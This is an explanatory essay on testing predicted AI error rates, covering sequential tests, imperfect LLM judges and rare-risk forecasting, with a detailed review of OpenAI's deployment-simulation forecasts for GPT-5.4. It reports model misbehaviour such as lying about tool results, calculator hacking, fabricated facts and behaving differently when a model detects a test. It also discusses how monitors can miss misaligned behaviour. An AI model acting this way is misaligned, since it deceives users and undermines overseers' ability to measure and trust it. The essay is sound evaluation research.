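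These figures assume that the agency draws individual answers at random. If it drew whole conversations instead, one muddled conversation might contribute five errors. Twenty expected errors would then come from four bad conversations on average, and six bad conversations would be enough to exceed 29 errors. The sample would contain six or more 21 per cent of the time, so an assistant that met the prediction would fail the test that often.

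### What a passed check supports

Suppose the advisers confirm 22 errors. That result doesn't refute the expectation, but it doesn't necessarily support it either. In *Severe Testing* (2025), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that support requires *severity*, which means that the data agree with the claim and that the test would probably have produced less favorable results if the claim were false. She took the term from Popper, who she thinks never developed it adequately, and gave it a statistical form.

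The severity of the agency's result depends on how often a count above 22 would have appeared if the true rate were worse than some limit. At a true rate of 40, a higher count would appear 99.9 per cent of the time, so 22 is excellent evidence that the rate is below 40. At 30 it would appear 92 per cent of the time, which is still good evidence. At 25 the figure falls to 68 per cent, and at 20 to 28 per cent. The agency can therefore say with some confidence that its assistant makes fewer than 30 serious errors per 100,000, but it has not shown that the rate is at most 20.

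To show at the usual 95 per cent standard that the true rate is below 20, the agency would need a count of 12 or fewer. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 20 would produce a count that low only 4 per cent of the time, while one with a true rate of 8 would do so 94 per cent of the time. Counts from 13 to 28 neither prove nor disprove the expectation. To be able to prove its figure as well as disprove it, the agency must either check more answers or claim a figure well above the rate it expects.

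*Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) describes power and severity as connected but not identical. The agency can calculate power before release because power depends only on the plan. Severity also depends on the observed count, so a count of 13 supports the agency's claim better than a count of 28, although both pass.

One objection to Mayo's definition is that it depends on what "false" means. *Error and Inference* (2011) argues that requiring a high probability of failing "if H were false" assumes an unrealistic gap between the claim and its opposite. If the true rate is 21, the agency's claim is false, but the test would detect this only about 6 per cent of the time. No practical sample could separate 20 from 20.1. The objection is correct, and it gives the agency a reason to name the rate it wants to be sure of detecting. Stating that "we will detect a rate of 40 with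 97 per cent probability" gives critics a claim they can assess, which merely calling the test severe does not.

The choice of that alternative rate can also mislead. Many statisticians measure evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Mayo objects that a hypothesis can fit the data better than a poor alternative and still be badly supported. If the agency compared a rate of 20 with a rate of 100, a count of 35 would favour 20 by about 19 billion to one, even though 35 is well over the threshold that refutes 20. The true rate is probably between the two, but the comparison doesn't include any rate in that range.

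Her other complaint is that Bayes factors don't reflect how the testers got the data. Suppose the true rate is 30. With one sample, the assistant would pass 40 per cent of the time. If the agency drew three samples and reported only the lowest count, the assistant would pass 79 per cent of the time, and the published number would look the same. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) notes that, on Mayo's account, readers have to audit the whole testing context, including the unreported parts. The paper casts doubt on whether preregistration makes this easier when researchers may deviate from their plans.

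### Why silence is weak evidence

Monitoring often finds no errors. After *n* answers without one, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If each answer has probability *p* of being wrong, the probability of finding no errors in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*), which falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. Only rates above about 3/*n* would have produced an error at least 95 per cent of the time.

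Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, who see complication rates of zero in the literature and sometimes in their own practice. The paper credits the rule to Hanley and gives it for *n* above 30. By this rule, a surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death cannot rule out a death rate of 6 per cent.

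If the agency checks 1,000 answers and finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 300 per 100,000, fifteen times its prediction. It would need to check 15,000 answers without finding a serious error to lower that limit to the predicted 20 per 100,000. But an assistant with a true rate of exactly 20 would produce 15,000 answers without a serious error only 5 per cent of the time. To establish a low but nonzero error rate, the agency would therefore do better to check a larger sample in which it expects some errors than to wait for a sample with none.

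The rule gives an upper limit rather than a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the overestimate grows when people combine several such limits. If the agency found no cases of ten different harms and added the ten limits of 3/*n*, it would get 30/*n*, which greatly overstates the likely combined rate.

### The smallest unlisted failure that monitoring would notice

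So far the agency has counted one kind of failure that it thought of beforehand. It might also expect that no important new kind will appear. To make that expectation refutable, it has to say how common a new kind of failure must be for monitoring to detect it reliably.

OpenAI forecast how often its model GPT-5.4 would misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a "detectable-incidence threshold". They fixed three numbers in advance. An audit would count a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least 10 times in the sample, they allowed for at most 10 new kinds, and the total risk of missing any kind at or above the threshold would be at most 5 per cent. The sample came to about 700,000 conversations.

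The threshold rate above which OpenAI would notice a kind of misbehaviour has to be high enough that it would rarely appear fewer than 10 times. Dividing 10 by 700,000 gives 1.4 per 100,000, which is too low. Misbehaviour at that rate would appear 10 times on average, but fewer than 10 times nearly half the time.

How rare depends on the number of kinds. If there are 10, and the chance of missing any of them must stay below 5 per cent, it is enough for each to have a chance below 0.5 per cent, since the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. OpenAI therefore needed the average number λ for which

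P(fewer than 10 occurrences) = 0.5 per cent

The Poisson formula gives an expected count (λ) of 20. Over 700,000 conversations, that is about 2.86 per 100,000, or one in 35,000. A new kind of misbehaviour would have to be at least that common before OpenAI could count on seeing it 10 times. This is twice the rate of one in 70,000 found by dividing 10 by 700,000.

Sharing the risk among ten kinds of failure raises the threshold only a little. With a single kind and the whole 5 per cent assigned to it, λ would be 15.7 and the threshold 2.24 per 100,000. The number of conversations has a much larger effect. If the benefits agency applied OpenAI's rules to its 100,000 answers, the threshold would be 20 per 100,000. The agency then could not rely on noticing a new kind of failure even if it were almost as common as all the serious errors the agency expected put together.

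The derivation assumes that the audit detects every behaviour that occurs at least 10 times, which Williams and colleagues call perfect recall. They offer what they describe as limited evidence for this: the audit would have caught one earlier, fairly common behaviour. If an audit recognised only half the occurrences of a new behaviour, and still needed to recognise 10, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If it could not recognise the behaviour at all, perhaps because the model's stated reasoning concealed it, more traffic would not help. The limit of 10 kinds is also a guess, though it matters less. With 50 kinds just at the threshold, the upper bound on the chance of missing at least one would rise from 5 to 25 per cent.

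Even when all the assumptions hold, "no new misbehaviour above the threshold" can still mean a lot of misbehaviour in a large deployment. At a rate just under 2.86 per 100,000, a billion conversations would contain more than 28,000 cases.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

A known kind of failure also goes uncounted if the detector misses it. Suppose the agency can no longer afford its benefits advisers and counts the answers that its screening model flags. Let *p* be the true share of seriously wrong answers, *s* the share of those that the model flags, and *f* the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. The share of all answers that it flags is then

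*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

which we can solve for the true share:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose the screening model catches 80 per cent of serious errors, wrongly flags 10 acceptable answers per 100,000, and flags 26 answers per 100,000 overall. Subtracting the 10 false flags from the 26 leaves 16, and dividing by 0.8 gives a *p* of about 20 per 100,000. In a typical sample of 100,000 answers, the model would catch 16 of the 20 serious errors and wrongly flag 10 acceptable answers.

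The answer is sensitive to *f*. If *f* were 20 rather than 10 per 100,000, the same 26 flags would imply only 7.5 real errors. Measuring *f* that accurately takes a lot of human work. By the 3/*n* rule, the agency would need 30,000 acceptable answers with no false flags to show that *f* is at most 10 per 100,000. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calibrated GPT-5.4 as a judge of whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 others. That may be accurate enough for measuring something common, but 3 in 94 is about 3,200 false flags per 100,000, too many to detect a real rate of 20 per 100,000.

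The agency's original plan avoids most of this difficulty, because advisers check every flagged answer and *f* is therefore close to zero. The remaining problem is the share of errors that never reach an adviser. If the screening model catches 95 per cent of serious errors, the true count is about 5 per cent higher than the confirmed count, which hardly matters. If it catches half, an assistant with a true rate of 40 produces about 20 confirmed errors. The test then detects that assistant 3 per cent of the time instead of the intended 97 per cent, because the assistant appears to match the prediction.

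*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a detector this poor, a language model that judged conversations with transaction agents already in use and caught about a fifth of the defect patterns. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that, without independent human data, a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate. If a judge like this flags one case in ten, the formula puts the true share between 29 and 56 per cent. The paper cautions that this is only an order of magnitude, because it measured the judge's success on patterns rather than single turns.

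*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, *s* − *f*, is small. It also warns that reusing a calibration for a new model assumes that the judge performs equally well on the old and new models. This assumption may fail when a developer releases a better assistant, which might make fewer crude errors and more plausible ones. *s* would then fall with each release, and the corrected rate would look better than it should.

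How the agency measures *s* matters too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends estimating both kinds of error on validation samples drawn by the same design as the main sample, since examples chosen for convenience may be easier to classify than the real ones. This takes a lot of reading when errors are very rare. If the screening model misses 10 errors in 100,000 answers, advisers would have to read about 10,000 unflagged answers to find one of them, which would take over 300 hours. The agency's planted errors avoid this work, provided they are as hard to spot as natural ones.

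### Looking at the data more than once

The threshold of 29 is valid for a single test, made after the agency has checked all 100,000 answers. Few teams will wait that long before looking at the results. Suppose the agency tests each week's 25,000 answers separately. It expects 5 errors a week, and 10 or more would occur by chance in 3 per cent of weeks. If it uses 10 as the weekly threshold, the chance of at least one false refutation is 12 per cent over the four weeks and 81 per cent over a year.

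*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals hold only at a sample size chosen beforehand, so they do not hold when someone keeps checking until the numbers seem alarming. In an experiment in *Who Drifted* (2026), a common monitoring method that repeatedly compares recent averages raised false alarms on 75 per cent of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67 per cent of those from another.

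Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. One way to understand them is to imagine a sceptic who starts with £1 and bets on every answer that the assistant's true error rate is 40 per 100,000, while the agency offers odds based on its predicted rate of 20. Each serious error doubles her money, because errors are twice as likely on her hypothesis. Each acceptable answer costs her about one part in 5,000. After *t* answers and *K* errors she has about

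2^K × e^(−t/5,000)

pounds. If the agency is right, these bets are fair at best. A result called Ville's inequality says that her chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is then at most one in 20, however often anyone looks. The agency can therefore treat the moment when she reaches £20 as a refutation, with a false-alarm risk of at most 5 per cent over the whole life of the test.

The sceptic reaches £20 with 12 errors after 25,000 answers, 19 after 50,000, 26 after 75,000 or 34 after 100,000. A single look at the end would need only 29 errors, but looking earlier lets the agency find out quickly if the assistant is dreadful. If the true rate were 100 errors per 100,000 answers, the sceptic would typically win within about two days of sampling, and the agency would not have to leave the assistant running for another three and a half weeks to complete the test.

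*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proposes a similar test for withdrawing approval from a system in use. The evaluator registers a reference failure rate in advance and spreads the bets over many higher rates to avoid having to guess how bad the system might become. Approval ends when the winnings reach 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. The guarantee against false alarms holds as long as the chance of failure, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds the registered rate, even if successive outcomes aren't independent.

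A false-alarm guarantee that holds however many times a team checks the data is stricter than most teams need if they plan to stop after a month. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method by Sadhuka and others that uses past data to set a lower alarm threshold. The lower threshold detects more problems, but the false-alarm guarantee then holds only with high probability, because the past data may have been unrepresentative.

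Sequential tests of a fixed rate can miss a late rise in errors. Suppose the assistant makes errors at a rate of 10 per 100,000 for three weeks, and then the government changes a benefit and the rate jumps to 40. By the end of the third week, the sceptic has less than a hundredth of a penny left, and a bad fourth week will not bring her anywhere near £20. The total error count will probably be about 18, so the ordinary test will pass the assistant as well. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring after release as a different problem, that of detecting a change point, when the system enters a new regime. The agency can use a fixed-rate test to check whether the agency's original prediction was right, and a change detector to check whether the assistant has become worse since. The change detector in effect gives the sceptic fresh money from time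 to time.

### Failures too rare or too harmful to wait for

All these tests rely on counting failures. That is acceptable when the failure is a wrong answer about benefits that an adviser can correct. But a developer who worries that its model might help someone make a chemical weapon can't wait for refutation, because the refuting observation would be the attack. Waiting would also be slow, since under the 3/*n* rule it takes 30 million conversations without a failure to support the claim that the failure occurs no more than once in ten million. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would be unlikely to contain a failure that occurs at that rate; the chance is about 10 per cent.

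Developers can track leading indicators instead. Many companies' safety policies rely on a version of this, using tests to detect a weaker ability, or precursor, before a model acquires the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the weaker and the dangerous ability may be so small that a model crosses it between two rounds of testing. A third factor may also produce both abilities at the same time, leaving no warning period.

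Testers can easily underestimate what a model can already do. In a published benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of one class of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. A developer that had taken the 5 per cent result as evidence that the model was far from dangerous would have learned of its greater abilities from another team's work. So failing to find a precursor to a dangerous ability is good evidence of safety only if the developer has reasons to think that the precursor would appear first and that its tests would detect it.

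Another approach extrapolates from rare outputs. A language model's output is partly random, so a question that it refuses a hundred times may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues call this chance the question's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues measured these probabilities for a small set of questions and found that the highest ones rose in a regular way as the set grew.

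Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 10⁻⁶ probability of eliciting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions. It would be about 2.67 for 10,000 questions and 1.78 for 100,000, or probabilities of about one in 460 and one in 60. A developer who has seen no harmful answers in testing can therefore predict that some question in a larger deployment will produce them regularly. In practice, the method fits a line through the ten highest values.

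Jones and colleagues used 900 questions about making dangerous substances to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, including test sets of only 100 questions, the share was 72 per cent. Their method forecast too low a risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average question. A tenfold error would be serious for the benefits agency, but it is tolerable when the alternative is a test that found nothing. Most of these experiments measured stand-ins for harm, such as the probability of a specific harmful sentence, because sampling full answers takes a lot of computation.

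Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a technique called importance sampling to match ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled its answers, and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the altered model gives one time in ten and the original one time in 10,000 counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates the original model's risk. The technique could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers in 500 attempts, and the 3/*n* rule would then allow a risk as high as 0.6 per cent.

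Asking each question only once can greatly underestimate how many questions a model will answer harmfully over repeated attempts. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B, which its developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful questions when asked each one once. After 10,000 attempts at each question, it had answered 74 per cent of them harmfully at least once.

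Forecasts like these let developers state expectations about catastrophic risks, and monitoring can refute those expectations before a catastrophe happens. A developer could predict that none of the first 100,000 questions after release will have an elicitation probability above one in 60, and test the riskiest ones privately. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a measure of how close a model is to some undesired behaviour. But the forecast only covers the model's outputs, so a developer still has to argue separately about how many harmful outputs would lead to harm.

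The extrapolation also depends on future questions resembling those in the test set. Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts under changes in what people ask, and their largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the worst of 25 rewordings raised this to 28 per cent. They could still use a sample of 30 per cent of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the unseen ones. This is easier than predicting what strangers will ask, because the unseen rewordings came from the same generator and apparently from the same original questions.

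Angell and colleagues' technique also requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering. It relies on an automated judge, and they warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could behave harmfully in ways the judge would not detect. People who want harmful answers can also make a forecast wrong by trying different wordings and sharing the one that works, so a question that was one in 100,000 during testing can become common within a week of release.

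## OpenAI's forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave

To predict how a new chatbot will behave, a developer needs to know what people will ask it, and the best available guide is what they asked the previous one. OpenAI used this idea in 2026 to forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues recorded predicted rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, along with rules for scoring them, and checked the predictions against about 700,000 conversations from the weeks after release. Three-quarters of the predictions were within a factor of two of the observed rate. Overall, however, they were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model it replaced.

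### How deployment simulation works

*Deployment simulation* means replaying past user conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave once released. Suppose someone discussed a holiday with GPT-5.2 in January and then asked it to look up the ferry times. OpenAI draws that request at random from its stored conversations, keeps everything up to and including it, and discards GPT-5.2's reply. GPT-5.4 then writes its own reply. After repeating this for many conversations, OpenAI runs an automated audit that searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet.

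The fourth step produces the forecast. For each kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI uses a fixed grader, a set of instructions that another language model follows to judge replies. If a grader flags 20 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. After the release, OpenAI applies the same graders to GPT-5.4's replies to real users and compares the resulting rates with the forecasts.

Williams, Raymond and Carroll described a forerunner of the method, which they called production evaluations, on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025. OpenAI then tried it for the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model's safety report. The report mainly compares the model with GPT-5.2, because OpenAI never made a GPT-5.3 Thinking.

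Conventional safety tests are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because testers choose prompts that are likely to cause misbehaviour. GPT-5.4 gave unacceptable replies 21 per cent of the time on OpenAI's hard prompts about harassment, but the rate in ordinary use was about 0.06 per cent.

Models can also often recognise tests, and may behave better when they do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real ones and tests. It labelled as tests 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones, and at least 98.9 per cent of every group of conventional tests. This is good evidence that the model has trouble telling replayed conversations from real ones. However, the simulated conversations used GPT-5.2's own replies. When OpenAI replays old conversations with a new model, the earlier replies come from a different model, and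 the new model might detect that they differ from what it would write.

### What OpenAI registered, and when

Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate or replies that encourage a user to depend on the model emotionally. Most of the other nine cover deception. In "lying about tools", for example, the model misreports what a tool returned or invents a result. In "calculator hacking", it uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it had run a search.

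OpenAI measured GPT-5.4's behavior from March 12 to 26, which was 7 to 21 days after the release. It made the forecasts by replaying about 200,000 conversations, sampled from those GPT-5.2 had between December 11 and January 31. The study covered ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of the models, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. It excluded business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, software built on OpenAI's models, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Even a perfect forecast would therefore not show how GPT-5.4 behaves inside another company's product.

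Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses. H1 was that the simulation would forecast more accurately than a baseline that assumed no change from GPT-5.2. H2 was that it would also forecast more accurately than a baseline built from OpenAI's hard prompts, a comparison possible only for nine categories of disallowed content. H3 was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur above the detectable rate of about 2.9 per 100,000.

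The hard-prompt baseline needs a way to turn a test score into a rate of misbehaviour in use. For each category, Williams and colleagues took three earlier models and fitted the line

log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + β

They then put GPT-5.4's test result into the formula. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so this baseline is easier to beat than it might seem. It is still a reasonable comparison because OpenAI had been using the same tests to decide on releases.

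Williams and colleagues deposited their first forecasts on March 6 and describe this as before the release. However, the system card is dated March 5, and *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the same date for the release. The window opened on March 12, seven days after release, which also implies a March 5 release. The one-day discrepancy hardly affects the test, because the forecasts were deposited before the window opened.

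Williams and colleagues registered new forecasts on April 20, after making the simulation more realistic. They left the categories, window, hypotheses and scoring unchanged. By then GPT-5.4 had been in use for over six weeks and the measurement window had closed, but they report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. The main results therefore concern *outcome-blinded forecasts*, which are fixed before the forecasters see the outcomes, though possibly after the release. Blinding prevents a team from adjusting its predictions to fit the data. But forecasts made in April could not have informed a decision to release the model in March, and outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that nobody looked at the data early.

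### How the scoring works

A forecast of 10 per 100,000 might meet an observed rate of 12, and there are several ways to say how bad that is. For H1 and H2, the score was the *binomial negative log-likelihood*, which measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were correct. With a forecast probability *p*, and *K* flagged replies among *N*, the score per reply is

−(*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)) / *N*

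Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best average score over many samples by stating the true rate. A forecast of exactly zero would receive an infinite penalty if even one case appeared. To prevent this, Williams and colleagues calculate each rate as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), which turns zero cases in 200,000 into a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000.

OpenAI uses a simpler measure for most of its descriptions, the *symmetric multiplicative error*. This is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 has an error of 2 whether the observed rate is 5 or 20.

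The two measures can rank the same mistakes differently. For fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise, the forecast was 127 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 322, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. But if one point is one hundred-thousandth, the fabricated-facts forecast scored about 104 points worse than a perfect forecast and the calculator-hacking forecast only about 73 points worse, because fabricated facts are much more common. A forecast for extremist content was too low by a factor of 3.5 but scored less than 3 points worse than a perfect one.

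The likelihood score therefore gives little weight to rare categories and doesn't account for how harmful each category is. Williams and colleagues write that they care more about large multiplicative errors, but that these aren't well suited to statistical testing. A developer who worries mainly about extremism should look at that category separately rather than rely on the average.

### The verdicts on the three hypotheses

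To test H1 and H2, Williams and colleagues subtracted the baseline's score from the simulation's in each category. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test therefore reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination. The *p*-value is the share of combinations whose average favours the simulation at least as much as the observed average does. Twenty categories give about a million combinations and nine give 512.

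| Forecasts | H1: against "no change" | H2: against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered March 6 | Better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| Revised April 20, outcomes unseen | Better in 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | Better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

The results did not support H1 at any stage. In the corrected analysis, the "no change" baseline had a slightly better average score than the simulation, although the simulation did better in 11 categories. Three categories largely determined the difference in averages. The simulation scored 97 points better than the baseline on lying about tools, but 100 points worse on fabricated facts and 57 points worse on calculator hacking.

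The April result for H1 looked better because of a copying mistake. Williams and colleagues had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000, when it was 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate turned out to be 322, so the wrong baseline made a forecast of "no change" look much less accurate than it was. Correcting this figure accounts for the whole change in *p* from 0.20 to 0.66. The mistake is a good reason to have someone outside the team check the baseline as well as the forecast.

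H2 did better, with a *p*-value of 0.047, under the usual limit of 0.05. But that value comes from an analysis that Williams and colleagues corrected after seeing the outcomes, because they had found a programming error in the hard-prompt baseline. They therefore decline to call the result confirmatory. Both corrections improved the methods that OpenAI's own was compared with, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for them. Still, the forecasts from March 6 did not clearly beat the hard prompts either.

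Nearly all of the simulation's net advantage over the hard prompts came from the sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism categories. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the hard prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, such as requests for help with fraud, so the baseline predicted only 0.7 bad replies per 100,000 in use. The simulation predicted 12, and the observed rate was 11.4. Once a model passes every item on a test, the test cannot show whether its error rate has fallen further, or by how much. Replayed conversations don't have this problem if the sample is large enough.

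The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is consistent with H3. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is the only earlier misbehaviour that the audit is known to have been able to catch.

OpenAI did not state in any of the three hypotheses what result would refute the forecast for an individual category. H1 and H2 are about averages, so the forecast for calculator hacking could be wrong by a factor of 21 without contradicting anything OpenAI had registered. If OpenAI had given a range for each category, such as "between 1 and 4 per 100,000", readers could have told which forecasts were wrong.

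### Where the simulation improved on "no change"

The average result for H1 combines some impressive forecasts with some very poor ones. All rates in this table are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
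| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the kind Popper thought should count, because the rate tripled and nobody relying on GPT-5.2's record would have expected that. The forecasts of fewer confirmation requests and less reasoning about tests were also right, and both were far from the old rates.

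Some measures sound more favourable to the simulation but are weaker evidence than they seem, because a forecast of "no change" scores about as well on them for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the research, gives a median multiplicative error of 1.5 across several models. For GPT-5.4 alone, the median calculated from the published rates is about 1.5 for both the simulation and "no change". Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates over three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for "no change". Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that gets their order roughly right will produce a high correlation.

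Williams and colleagues respond that "no change" does well because many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer than "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. They argue that large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model, which seems right. But dividing the categories this way is bound to hurt the baseline in the first group, because "no change" is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category there, and by less than that in the rest.

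### The 92 per cent figure

In the study's best-known result, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), compared with 54 per cent for the hard prompts. The cases came from three releases, and for two of those, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI made its predictions after the outcomes were available. Only four cases came from GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right. Some summaries nevertheless present the 92 per cent as a finding about GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the figure without giving the number of cases or mentioning that the results did not support H1.

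The 13 cases include only disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got the direction right in 8, and the hard prompts got 9 right. It is reasonable to give small changes less weight, since chance can produce many of them, but nobody knows before a release which changes will be large.

A developer deciding on a release would want to know how often the simulation is right when it predicts a large change. According to the published rates, it predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. Both mistakes concerned GPT-5.2. In one, the simulation predicted that replies helping with violent crime would become less than half as common, but they became more common. This is a good record, though the sample is small and most of the forecasts in it were not blind.

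Predictions from the hard prompts were wrong in 6 of the 13 cases, and 3 of those 6 were about extremism. Every model involved had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so the baseline predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as a mistake. This is a weakness of the hard prompts, but those three predictions lacked a direction rather than having the wrong one.

### Why some forecasts missed

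Calculator hacking was the largest miss. A sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 12 cases at the rate OpenAI forecast, but nearly 250 at the observed rate. For emotional reliance, it would contain about 74 cases at the forecast rate and about 225 at the observed rate. Both forecasts were below GPT-5.2's rates, so someone reading them in advance would have expected GPT-5.4 to improve, but both rates more than doubled. All five GPT-5.4 forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of two were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety forecast.

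A forecast of this kind can fail for two reasons. People may have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. Or the simulation may be unfaithful, so that the model replies differently in a replay than it would in ChatGPT, even to the same conversation. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed its own conversations with it. Any difference between those replies and the real ones has to come from the replay environment, apart from chance, because the model and the conversations are the same. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

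forecast ÷ observed = (replay of old conversations ÷ replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations ÷ observed)

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, replaying the new conversations gives 12, and the observed rate is 24. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the replay environment for a factor of 2, so the observed rate is 2.4 times the forecast. The two errors can also offset each other, in which case a forecast may be accurate by luck.

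The replay environment caused most of the error in the largest misses. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfectly faithful environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. They suspect the main cause was that OpenAI generated the replayed answers with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they say they have since fixed. A web search in a replay may also return different results from the original search. This would matter particularly for calculator hacking, because that behaviour consists of misusing the browser.

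This finding is encouraging for the method because engineers can improve a replay environment but can't keep users' requests from changing. Developers can also check the simulation before a release by replaying the old model's conversations with that same model and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. For harassment, GPT-5.2 had a simulated rate of 37.6 per 100,000 and a real one of 56.0, so the simulation was about a third too low. Scaling up OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4 by the same ratio would have raised it from 36.5 to 54, closer to the observed rate of 63.4. However, the same adjustment would have made the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing worse, so a bias measured on one model doesn't always carry over to the next.

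The change in conversations had a smaller effect, but OpenAI made this part of the problem harder than necessary by replaying only old conversations, the newest from almost six weeks before the measurement window opened. Williams and colleagues had chosen a long sampling period for coverage, but later analysis suggested that recent conversations would have been better. They found that, in a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changes the model's standing instructions during a deployment, which may explain some of that variation.

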